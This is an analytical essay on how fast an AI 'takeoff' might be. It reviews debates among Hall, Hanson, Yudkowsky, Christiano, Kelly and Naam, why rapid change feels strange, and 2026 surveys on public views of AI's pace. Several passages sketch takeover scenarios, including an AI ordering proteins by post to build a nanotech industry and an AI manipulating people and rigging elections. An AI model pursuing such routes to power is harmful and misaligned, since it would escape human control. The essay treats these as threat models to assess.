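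The calculation gives the speed of the new economy, but not how long the change to it would take. Hall compared the change with the growth of the internet and estimated about a decade. He saw the singularity as the second half of the information revolution, when it would extend to most physical and intellectual work, and he expected the shift to happen in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s.

The table shows what these doubling times would mean if they lasted for two years.

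| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Size of the economy after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | Recent growth in Hanson's data | 1.1 times as large |
| 4 years | First stage of Christiano's "slow takeoff" | 1.4 times as large |
| 1 year | Hall's estimate | 4 times as large |
| 1 month | Slow end of Hanson's range | About 17 million times as large |

The world economy has never grown at any of the three faster rates. Hall's ten-year transition would therefore be a far greater upheaval than the Industrial Revolution.

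### How Hall's dates compare with 2026

In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, Hall guessed that researchers would discover the "secret trick" of AI, how to get a mind to extend itself, during the 2010s. In the 2020s, he thought, machines would learn new tasks as people do. Most would be software, such as a secretary built into a computer or an intelligent telephone receptionist, though he imagined a robot butler would be a status symbol for a while. AI would begin to put significant pressure on the economy by 2030.

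His forecast for software was good, and perhaps too cautious. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, and by 2026 AI could do much more than secretarial work. Household robots are further behind. Even the laundry folding that Erdil predicts for 2027 is only a small part of a butler's job.

Hall expected early laboratory versions of nanomachines in 2030 or 2040. He thought a major, well-funded effort could produce them within a decade, but he did not expect such an effort to happen. He also suggested that AI engineers might greatly shorten the time between a working nanomachine and useful products.

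### A faster scientific community

Hall also asked what a self-improving AI would be like. As of 2009, every AI learning system had eventually stopped improving. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, he used biological evolution and the scientific community as examples of systems that do keep learning.

A scientist's IQ stays much the same throughout life, but science still improves because new instruments, methods and results spread from one scientist to many others, who use them to make further discoveries. Hall concluded that a self-improving AI would look much like the scientific community but run faster, making the discoveries that humans would have made anyway, only sooner.

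He imagined a robot whose brain contained the equivalent of 100,000 highly capable people, all thinking 100 times faster than normal. He was willing to call this a "hyperhuman intellect", but thought those people could have understood anything it understood, given enough centuries.

This is a better argument against Vinge's event horizon than against a hard takeoff. If experiments could keep up, a community that thinks 100 times faster than people outside it would produce a century of science every year, even if those people could eventually understand all of it.

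Hall expected a slower change because of diminishing returns. In Foresight Institute's *The heavily-loaded takeoff*, he compared his computer with the ones he had used around 1980. The new machine could do the basic calculations of a million old ones, but it did not make him a million times as productive. The old text editor had given him at least a tenth of the value of the new one, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing. People use a scarce resource for the most valuable jobs first, so each addition goes to a less valuable job. Hall expected AI and nanotechnology to follow the same pattern, and wrote that the "really weird stuff" would probably not arrive until after the middle of the century.

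He allowed for exceptions, such as scientific simulations, which can make good use of all the computing power they get. AI research may be another. If so, extra AI labour would remain valuable in the activity that matters most for a hard takeoff, even if it did little for text editing.

### Many producers and many weaker systems

Hanson doubted that one group could build an economy of its own. In *Whither Manufacturing?* (2008), he argued that nanotechnology gives no general reason to expect a boom in local production. Where people make things depends on whether the savings from large-scale production outweigh its costs.

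His example was computing. In the 1970s, many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because processing was cheaper on larger machines. They had overlooked the administrative costs of sharing, and users eagerly bought personal computers even though processing on them cost more. Hanson thought people had drawn too broad a lesson from this case and now imagined a fridge-sized nanofactory in every home. In a passage quoted in The Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)*, he wrote that "there is no general law of increasingly local production", and noted that computing was becoming less local again.

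If the best nanofactories are large, specialised and dependent on suppliers, their owners will have to trade with the rest of the world and will struggle to grow faster than it does. This weakens Yudkowsky's idea of a factory that needs almost nothing from outside. But Hanson's argument is about the cheapest way to produce things, and an AI might accept much higher costs to be independent.

Yudkowsky asked in the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, why taking over the world should require more than a few proteins ordered by post, since ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, are already fairly general factories. Hanson replied that this assumed an extreme degree of intelligence, because a week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

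Another commenter gave an economic reason to expect warning. He guessed that a small group in a basement would need as much computing as 1,000 brains like Einstein's or Edison's running for a year to overtake existing technology. Long before such a group could afford that, large organisations would find it worth paying billions of dollars for the same ability. AI would then be used in so many places that one basement project would not stand out. The commenter was right that large organisations would have this ability first, but this does not rule out a sudden jump inside one of them.

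*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes a more general version of this argument. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something, so someone will probably build that version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, providing almost as much economic growth and military power. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world already full of AIs nearly as powerful. Christiano's "slow" takeoff can begin earlier than a hard one because these weaker AIs start changing the world first.

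Christiano also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a large improvement in that ability was still available when humans evolved. AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so they are less likely to leave such a large improvement until the last moment.

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had misunderstood his position. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, without first leaping from 3% to 3,000%. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

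Events up to late 2026 partly support each of them. AI has improved through a series of useful products from competing companies, which fits Christiano's argument. But its economic effects have lagged behind its abilities. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith writes that he thinks "AGI" or "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) is already here, but that the world has changed little apart from a boom in data centres. If the economic effects keep lagging, superintelligence could arrive before the four-year doubling that Christiano expected to precede it.

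### Experiments take time

In 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticised "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He developed the criticism in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site, The Technium.

Kelly argued that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how cells age just by reading the existing scientific literature. Finding out would take new experiments, many of which would give contradictory results and lead to further experiments. These can run only as fast as the cells change, so the work takes days, months or years.

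Kelly thought simulations help less than they seem to, because a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers then have to check in real time whether the omission mattered. He thought a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. He applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that people or machines can invent better minds only through data, trial and error.

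Parts of the essay are out of date. Kelly found no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, and thought exponential growth was limited to the resources going into it. His point about experiments doesn't depend on that claim. He also accepted that AI would speed up science significantly, and that he could be wrong about the rest.

*Think Twice* (2013) makes two replies to Kelly's original post. The first is that a better mind might need less evidence, so a superintelligence might learn from ten experiments what people would learn from a thousand. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew one until 1783. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait only six pixels by seven.

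The second reply is that researchers can speed up experimentation. They can design quicker experiments, run many at once, choose the most informative ones and waste less effort. The Second World War produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years, although physical processes ran no faster than before. The essay puts the wartime rate of innovation at three or four times the pre-war rate, a figure it describes as subjective.

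Running many experiments at once does not make each one shorter. Suppose treatments for ageing take five years to show an effect. Testing a thousand at once still takes five years, and a second round based on the results takes another five. Better thinking can reduce the number of rounds, and sometimes replace a slow test with a quicker one, but it can't eliminate the wait in every field. A hard takeoff is therefore easier to imagine in software, where a test may take minutes, than in medicine.

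Manufacturing also causes delays. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) says he believed in a hard takeoff after reading Yudkowsky, but changed his mind when he started making physical products. His company, comma, sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, or a component fails after 20 minutes. Goods from China spend three weeks on a boat, and a chip takes three months to make. Money can solve some of these problems, for example by paying for air freight. The three months needed to make a chip are harder to avoid, and they limit chip development to at most four successive generations a year.

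If delays of this kind give each turn of the loop a fixed minimum length, growth in an intelligence explosion cannot become infinite in a finite time, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, though it can still be extremely fast.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) extends Kelly's argument to the AI's own abilities. Reed thinks that an AI cannot get good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, difficult contact with the real world. If so, automating AI research inside a data centre would not quickly produce a superintelligence that is good at everything. Companies would first have to put AI to work across the economy, which is laborious and expensive.

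Forethought accepts that AI will run out of human examples to learn from once it passes human level, and that this will slow an intelligence explosion. But it expects the shortage to slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates.

If every improvement instead needs a fixed extra six months of real-world experience, the three take 18, 12 and 9 months, and no later improvement can take less than six. Forethought's reply works for delays that shrink as AI gets better, but Kelly and Hotz mostly describe fixed delays.

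### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that even AI research done entirely on computers might not produce an explosion. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates from the best current data that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

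If each improvement makes *k* further improvements possible, a loop just sustains itself when *k* is 1. Naam's estimate therefore implies a *k* between roughly 0.1 and 0.2. An improvement worth 1 would then lead to a total gain of only 1.1 to 1.25, and continued progress would depend on people and spending.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, lists Naam's main arguments:

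- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress will require exponentially more computing power and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign of accelerating.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Smith reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found an acceleration, but also that each unit of progress required more resources. Their economic model suggested that new ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that adding computing power and AI agents to a problem also adds waste and repetition. In a 2026 sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam likewise doubted that large groups of agents would bring dramatic gains. If he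 and Lambert are right, the millions of automated researchers that GovAI describes would achieve much less than their number suggests.

Evidence against Naam's claim about acceleration soon appeared. In the November 2026 report that Patel cited, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, though it described that figure as very uncertain. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR had found most useful.

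If METR's figures are right, the loop is stronger than Naam thought, but it may still be too weak for an explosion. If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, or 40% of all current progress. In the simple model, that corresponds to a *k* of roughly 0.4, which is at least twice Naam's figure but less than half of what the loop needs to sustain itself. This is a rough snapshot, and *k* could rise as AI takes over more of the research.

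Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. He also expects AI to keep improving extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Smith says he is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but thinks the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not one happens.

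## Why speed makes the idea feel strange

People who disagree about the speed of a takeoff may still expect the same outcome. But an outcome that people accept for the distant future can sound absurd when someone predicts it for next week. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky describes a digital civilisation that spans the galaxy. He thinks many people would find this plausible if humanity had 100,000 years to develop the technology, but he claims it could come much sooner.

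A singularity within a week can't be more probable than one within a century, because anything that happens within a week also happens within a century. That partly explains why the faster version is harder to believe. But people doubt many claims without finding them absurd, so the sense of absurdity needs another explanation.

How soon a takeoff begins is also separate from how fast it happens. It could begin in 2100 and last a week, or begin next year and last fifty years. The scenarios that sound most absurd tend to be both soon and fast, so it is hard to tell which of the two people are reacting to.

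### No time to adapt

The simplest explanation is that people can get used to almost anything, but not in a week. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago looking at modern jobs and thinking that people with plenty of food were playing games to entertain themselves. The change from that life to ours was enormous, but it took about forty generations, and each grew up with the earlier changes already in place. In a hard takeoff, one generation would have to absorb a change of that size.

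How fast something seems also depends on who is watching. In a comment during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky observed that humanity is growing explosively compared with the rest of the living world, but that this doesn't seem ridiculously fast to humans. He suggested keeping the word "foom" for things that are very fast relative to the observer.

If lack of time is what makes a takeoff feel strange, a week-long takeoff should feel as strange in 2100 as it would next year, and a fifty-year takeoff should feel tolerable even if it starts tomorrow. But lack of time explains fear better than disbelief. Vinge compared a hard takeoff to a natural disaster, yet nobody thinks earthquakes are absurd, even though one can destroy a city in a minute.

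### Poor intuition for compounding growth

People also underestimate how quickly compounding growth adds up, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, and excluded students of subjects such as mathematics and physics. They ran the experiment in March 2020, when the first wave of Covid-19 had put exponential growth in the news.

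Participants imagined a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and guessed, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days. Some learned that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others that they were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. Thirty days contain ten doublings, so the right answer is about a million.

| What participants learned | Median guess | Share who guessed too low |
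|---|---|---|
| Cases grow by 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases double every three days | 256,000 | 67% |

If the number of cases had grown each day by a constant 26% of the original 974, it would have reached only about 8,600. The median guess of 15,000 was far closer to this linear total than to the true one. Knowing about the bias did not protect people from it, since more than 80% of each group thought most other participants had guessed too low.

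Participants did better when growth was slower. With cases doubling every eight days, the right answer was about 13,000 and the median guess was 15,000. People given the same growth as a daily rate, 9%, had a median guess of 5,000.

Working through exponential growth step by step can improve people's estimates and change their attitudes. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told Americans how many coronavirus cases their country had and that the number was doubling every three days. Some participants estimated the total 15 days ahead directly, while others first estimated it at four intermediate points, three days apart. The step-by-step group gave final estimates 173% higher and was more supportive of social distancing.

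Something similar may happen with takeoff. Someone who imagines a month of ordinary progress, or perhaps twice that, will find it absurd that a month could transform the world. If this is the cause, the idea should feel less strange after working through the repeated doublings.

The bias does not fully explain why a distant date feels so much better, because reaching the same end state takes the same number of doublings at any speed. Perhaps people assume that a century is long enough for anything. The bias also does not make a hard takeoff likely. The researchers told participants in these experiments the doubling time, but nobody knows what it would be for AI that improves itself.

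### Near and far thinking

Hanson (2008) offered another explanation in *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*, written during his debate with Yudkowsky. He drew on a review by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who found that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. For example, students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory if they expected it to take place further in the future. When people considered going to a guest lecture a long way off, they cared more about how interesting it was and less about whether the time was convenient.

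Superintelligence in 2126 is like the distant lecture, because people can discuss whether it would be good without asking where the chips will come from. If someone predicts it for next Friday, people start wondering about chips, electricity, their jobs and their mortgages. The near version may also stir stronger feelings, because people react more to what they can imagine vividly, according to Nautilus' *Why Your Brain Isn’t Into the Future*.

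An event can seem distant because it is far off in time, happens far away, involves strangers or is unlikely. In *Near-Far Summary*, Hanson quotes Trope and Liberman's finding that thinking of an event as distant in one of these ways makes people think of it as distant in the others. A hard takeoff next Friday would be unlikely, worldwide and the work of alien minds, but very close in time. That combination may feel wrong even before anyone considers the evidence.

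If this explanation is right, how strange a takeoff feels depends more on when it happens than on how long it takes. A week-long takeoff in 2100 should feel tolerable, but it should feel stranger if someone describes in detail which factories would close and who would lose their jobs.

Hanson was mainly criticizing people who find grand scenarios convincing. He thought abstract thinking makes us overconfident about the distant future, too reliant on trends and theories, and careless about what is feasible. If he is right, people may be too comfortable with the idea of superintelligence arriving in a century, as well as too shocked that it could take only a week.

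Yudkowsky replied that a bias towards imagining a future with nine particular features doesn't mean the real future will have none of them. Hanson answered that people seem to keep adding matching features to a scenario, however many it already has. He had already accepted that a bias towards a belief doesn't make the belief false, but he thought it should make people hesitate.

A nearby threat may not stir strong feelings, however, if people don't believe in it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Only the 2060 date significantly raised their worry, perhaps because it seemed more credible.

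### Science fiction and prophecy

A claim can also sound strange because of what it resembles. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that Altman's statements often read like a teenager's first science-fiction novel. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Nordmann used religious language, calling the singularity a myth, comparing its supporters to earlier technological prophets, and describing the life they hope to have as uploaded minds as a "virtual paradise".

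A hard takeoff sounds like prophecy partly because of its speed. Many prophets have said that the world was about to end or be reborn, and so far they have all been wrong. Someone who predicts a hard takeoff within a few years is making a similar claim. The date matters less to the comparison with science fiction, since a swarm of nanobots sounds like fiction whether it arrives in 2027 or 2100.

These explanations would give different results if researchers asked people about takeoffs with different dates and durations.

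| Explanation | Starts in 2100, lasts a week | Starts next year, lasts fifty years | What should reduce the strangeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time to adapt | Strange | Tolerable | A longer transition |
| Poor intuition for compounding | Strange | Less strange | Working through the doublings |
| Near and far thinking | Tolerable | Strange | A later date or a vaguer description |
| Science fiction | Depends on the technology | Depends on the technology | Familiar technology |
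| Religious prophecy | Less strange | Less strange | A later date or a less complete transformation |

### The trouble with nanobots

*For FAI* (leplen, 2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how hard it is to separate speed from technology. It asks whether molecular nanotechnology was "putting our best foot forward". FAI stands for "friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe for humanity.

Leplen, who worked in materials science, accepted that AI could become smarter than humans and then take control by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning its opponents. The problem was the leap from a smart computer to nanobots. Writers seemed to skip over the physics, which set off "every crackpot alarm I have". Leplen compared building with atoms to assembling Lego by shaking the box while blindfolded. If leplen had come across this idea before the forum's better essays, the whole subject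 would have looked like soft science fiction.

Leplen suspected that people mentioned nanotechnology to make the story more believable, but for leplen it had the opposite effect. Vivid details often make a story more believable, even though each one makes it less probable. For example, if there is a 50% chance that AI will surpass humans and a 20% chance that it will then build nanobots, the chance of both is 10%.

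Yudkowsky responded by recommending *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's technical book on molecular machines, which he said contained plenty of physics. Other commenters said that nanobots were only one example of what a superintelligence might use, so the argument didn't depend on them. Leplen replied that the post was about how to persuade people, and that Drexler's ideas were too controversial to take for granted.

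Leplen complained about the technology and hardly mentioned dates, but the technology is in the story largely because it is fast. An AI that has to win elections and order parts from factories may need years to do what nanobots could let it do in days. Some commenters did object to the speed. One thought chemists had good reason to suspect that people were crackpots if they talked about an AI ordering enzymes by post and quickly turning them into a nanobot army. Another, who had tried to make a career in nanotechnology, thought Drexler had the physics right but that an AI would need longer than Yudkowsky expected.

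Speed doesn't always seem strange, though. One commenter mentioned that *E. coli* bacteria can double in 20 minutes, and nobody thinks of that as science fiction. Bacteria are familiar, and they haven't overrun the planet. The strongest reaction was to a suggestion that an AI might get a computer's hard disk to produce "femtotech", technology far smaller than an atom, within a millisecond, which Leplen thought was much less likely than unicorns.

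In this discussion, the idea seemed strange because an unfamiliar technology was supposed to appear very quickly and nobody described the steps needed to build it. The forum thread shows that someone can be comfortable with superintelligence and still reject a particular route to a fast takeoff, though one thread isn't enough to show how most people react.

### When strangeness is evidence

The fact that a claim feels strange is evidence against it only if false claims feel strange more often than true ones. Suppose someone gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and that 90% of false claims of this kind feel strange but only 60% of true ones do. If the claim feels strange, they should lower their estimate to about 14%.

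Leplen's alarm is probably worth something by this standard, because Leplen worked with the physics of materials and was alarmed by a specific step. A general feeling that the future can't be that weird is worth much less, because nobody has experience of superintelligence to base it on.

Nordmann thinks people should be more suspicious of the singularity, because its supporters extend trends carelessly. He also doubts that technology is accelerating at all, and compares his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while he, born in 1956, had mainly seen the development of computers.

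Computing power had doubled every 18 to 24 months, a pattern known as Moore's Law. But chip makers had used the pattern as a plan, spent heavily to keep up with it, and expected it to meet physical limits eventually. Nordmann saw no reason to assume that medicine or brain science would follow the same curve.

Nordmann's example was brain implants and similar devices that let people send signals to a computer. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, enough for five letters. Some extended this trend and predicted that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. If the speed had really kept rising twentyfold every four years, people would have been sending 40,000 letters a minute by 2018. Nordmann pointed out that the prediction did not account for how hard users had to concentrate to send anything.

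Even real exponential growth has to stop eventually. The disease in Schonger and Sele's experiment would stop spreading after about 69 days, because it would have infected everyone on Earth.

*If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes a related mistake, in which people suppose something improbable and then treat its consequences as inevitable. Someone starts by saying "if people could live forever" and is soon debating who should have a right to the treatment, as though it were on its way. Discussions of hard takeoff can go wrong in the same way when people begin with "if an AI had nanobots" and end up arguing about how many days humanity would have to respond. A sense of strangeness is useful when it makes them go back and check that assumption.

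Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce and should go to technologies that already exist. This is too strict, because an unlikely disaster can be bad enough to deserve preparation.

Nordmann's comparison with his grandmother depends on which changes are counted. In the comments on *Singular Simplicity*, a reader listed dozens of changes since 1957, including personal computers, MRI scanners and satellite navigation. More importantly, the reader argued that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity. The main question is whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself. Nordmann's criticism works well against forecasts that simply extend past trends, but it does little to answer Good's argument about machines designing better machines.

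### Every view is wild

For years, Karnofsky doubted that this century could be so important, probably mainly because the idea seemed strange. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he explains why he stopped trusting that reaction. He thinks AI could cause an explosion in productivity by 2100, which could soon lead to spacecraft that settle the galaxy. People alive today would then be at the start of the very short period in which the galaxy goes from almost lifeless to populated. He admits that delusions of grandeur seem a likelier explanation for believing this than its being true.

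He then considers a more conservative view, in which the same result takes 500 years, or even 100,000. Either delay would be too small to see on a timeline of the galaxy. On a chart that covers 15 billion years and is 1,500 pixels wide, 100,000 years takes up a hundredth of a pixel. So even on the conservative view, we live at an extraordinary moment.

Karnofsky concludes that our situation is strange whatever happens next, because space travel seems feasible and the galaxy looks empty. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity and its machines will never settle the galaxy. For example, settlement may be impossible, nobody may want it, or humanity may die out first and leave no intelligent machines behind. But he thinks it would take wild confidence to rule out settlement altogether.

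This is a good reason not to reject the end state because it sounds strange. If every alternative is strange too, strangeness can't help us choose between them. But the argument doesn't support a hard takeoff. On a chart too coarse to distinguish this century from the next thousand, a week and a decade also look the same. Someone could agree with everything Karnofsky says about the galaxy and still expect AI to take fifty years to transform the economy.

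The views also differ in how much has to happen and how quickly. A takeoff lasting a week requires every step of research, construction and testing to be finished in that week, while one lasting decades leaves time for failures. Most of the doubts that remain after Karnofsky's argument are about those steps, which people can investigate directly.

### Getting used to it

In June 2025, Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He thought people quickly came to take each new ability for granted. They were amazed when AI could write a beautiful paragraph, but soon began to ask when it would write a beautiful novel.

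He added that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If something doubles every year, it will be about a thousand times larger in ten years, and ten years ago it was about a thousandth of its present size. Both statements will still be true a decade from now. Because the curve looks the same from every point on it, people can't judge from its appearance how far along they are.

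Altman asked readers to compare how a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like. If people adapt as easily as he suggests, they can't judge how fast AI is improving by how normal life feels.

But life may also have felt normal because much of it had not changed. Altman noted that robots were not yet walking the streets and that people still died of disease. If he is right about habituation, someone who came home in 2025 after five years without news would be astonished by things that everyone else took for granted. If AI had changed little, they would soon feel at home. Such a person would probably be amazed by ChatGPT but find nearly everything else familiar.

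Altman was describing people who had years to adjust, so his remark is not evidence that they could adjust to the same changes in a week. He also accepted that progress would be very different if AI could do a decade's research in a month.

Habituation could also be dangerous in a gradual takeoff. People would have more time to notice problems and respond, but they may waste it if each new ability seems ordinary within a few months. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

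## What surveys show about public reactions to speed

If people object to advanced AI because it is arriving too fast, they should be more willing to accept the same technology when it arrives slowly. Surveys from 2026 give some evidence about this, but the main ones asked about AI progress in general, not about a takeoff lasting days or months.

### The AP-NORC poll

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 American adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September 2026. Participants came from a panel recruited by random sampling, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Another 27% chose "about right", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving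 too fast* (2026).

Most Americans therefore dislike the present pace of AI, but they might not accept the same result if it came more slowly. Someone who never wants superintelligence would probably answer "too fast", and so would someone who would welcome it in fifty years.

In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation. Since 64% thought AI was moving too fast, at least roughly one adult in six must consider human control this important without thinking the pace is too fast, so speed can't fully explain their concern.

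### What people expect, and when

Two other surveys suggest that most of the public does not expect anything like a hard takeoff, so people who object to the pace may have other reasons.

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected that by 2030 AI would be capable of making a Nobel-level discovery, whether or not anyone used it to make one. When the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure was 44%, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026).

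The researchers also used an economic model to calculate the growth each person's answers implied. The median result for 2030 was 5.4% a year for the public, which would double the economy in about 13 years, and 17.1% for the staff, which would double it in about four years and five months. Even the staff's figure is slightly below the 19% a year at which Christiano's "slow" takeoff begins.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The public sample came from an online panel that people had chosen to join. Between 12% and 21% of these respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. The staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. They also work for a company that has reason to believe in fast progress.

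The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The AI must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

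In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters had a median of 2047. The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 measure uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, not how long a takeoff would last. An expert could be unsure which decade AGI will arrive in and still expect superintelligence within weeks of it.

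AI may be progressing faster than these forecasts suggest. The experts' median prediction was that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

| Question | US public | People closer to AI, or better at forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% say yes | 91% of Anthropic staff say yes |
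| How much of your work time could AI cover by 2030? | 28% on average | 75% on average for Anthropic staff |
| When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success? | 2037 | 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters |
| Will AI have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years? | 42% say yes | 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters say yes |

The last two rows are weak evidence against the claim that speed drives people's reactions. The public expected the slowest progress and was the least positive about AI, while superforecasters expected the fastest and were the most positive. But the groups differ in many other ways. Experts may like AI because it is their field, and people with secure jobs may find rapid change less threatening. Still, the results show that people can expect fast progress without disliking AI.

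### What else "too fast" could mean

Many people who say AI is developing too fast may be worried about their jobs. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state. Overall, 64% of people feared job loss, and 56% had the second most common fear, that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking. AP-NORC's figure for "too fast" was also 64%, but this is a coincidence, and the two surveys can't show whether the same kinds of people gave both answers.

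*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults. Respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but did not expect it to create jobs. People with that outlook have good reason to want AI to slow down, even if they have never heard of a takeoff.

However, worries about jobs are partly worries about speed. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, who imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway around the clock and thinks he could lose his job. If those trucks arrive in 2028, he may have to find new work at 60. If they arrive in 2050, he will be in his eighties. The technology and its final effect on trucking are the same in both cases, but only the early date threatens his job. Younger people could still lose trucking jobs in 2050, or might never enter the trade.

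Others may mean that AI is moving too fast for the government to keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies. On this view, faster lawmaking would help as much as slower AI.

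Politics probably affects the answers too. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Both groups live with the same AI, so something other than its actual speed must explain the 22-point gap. People may be following their party's leaders. President Trump, a Republican, has argued against slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. But Republicans were also more likely to consider economic growth and competition with other countries important, and these priorities could have shaped their answers without Trump's influence.

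People under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over, according to Fortune. If the concern came mainly from unfamiliarity with new technology, older people would probably be more concerned. Younger people have more working years ahead, which fits the explanation based on jobs.

### An experiment that would separate speed from outcome

Asking people what they expect by a fixed date can't show whether the speed of AI progress or the size of the change worries them. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar for the public and the staff. But anyone who expects AI to do 80% of their work by 2030, instead of 20%, expects both faster progress and a larger change, so the link can't separate the two. Half of the public sample answered questions about 2027 instead of 2030, but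 these also measured what people thought would happen, not how they would feel about it.

Menon and Zhang's survey experiment on job losses comes closer, because it varied when the threat would arrive while keeping the threat much the same. Only the most distant date significantly raised worry. This counts against a simple version of the claim that people react most strongly to change that is close, unless they didn't believe the nearer dates. The experiment also didn't vary how long the change would take once it began.

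A better experiment would describe the same end state to every participant, such as a superintelligence that does most of the world's work. It would vary three details independently, and each participant would read one of the eight resulting versions.

| Detail | Two versions | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
| How long the transition takes | One week, or fifty years | Reaction to speed |
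| When it begins | Next year, or in 2100 | Reaction to nearness |
| Who is in charge afterwards | Elected governments, or the AI | Reaction to the destination |

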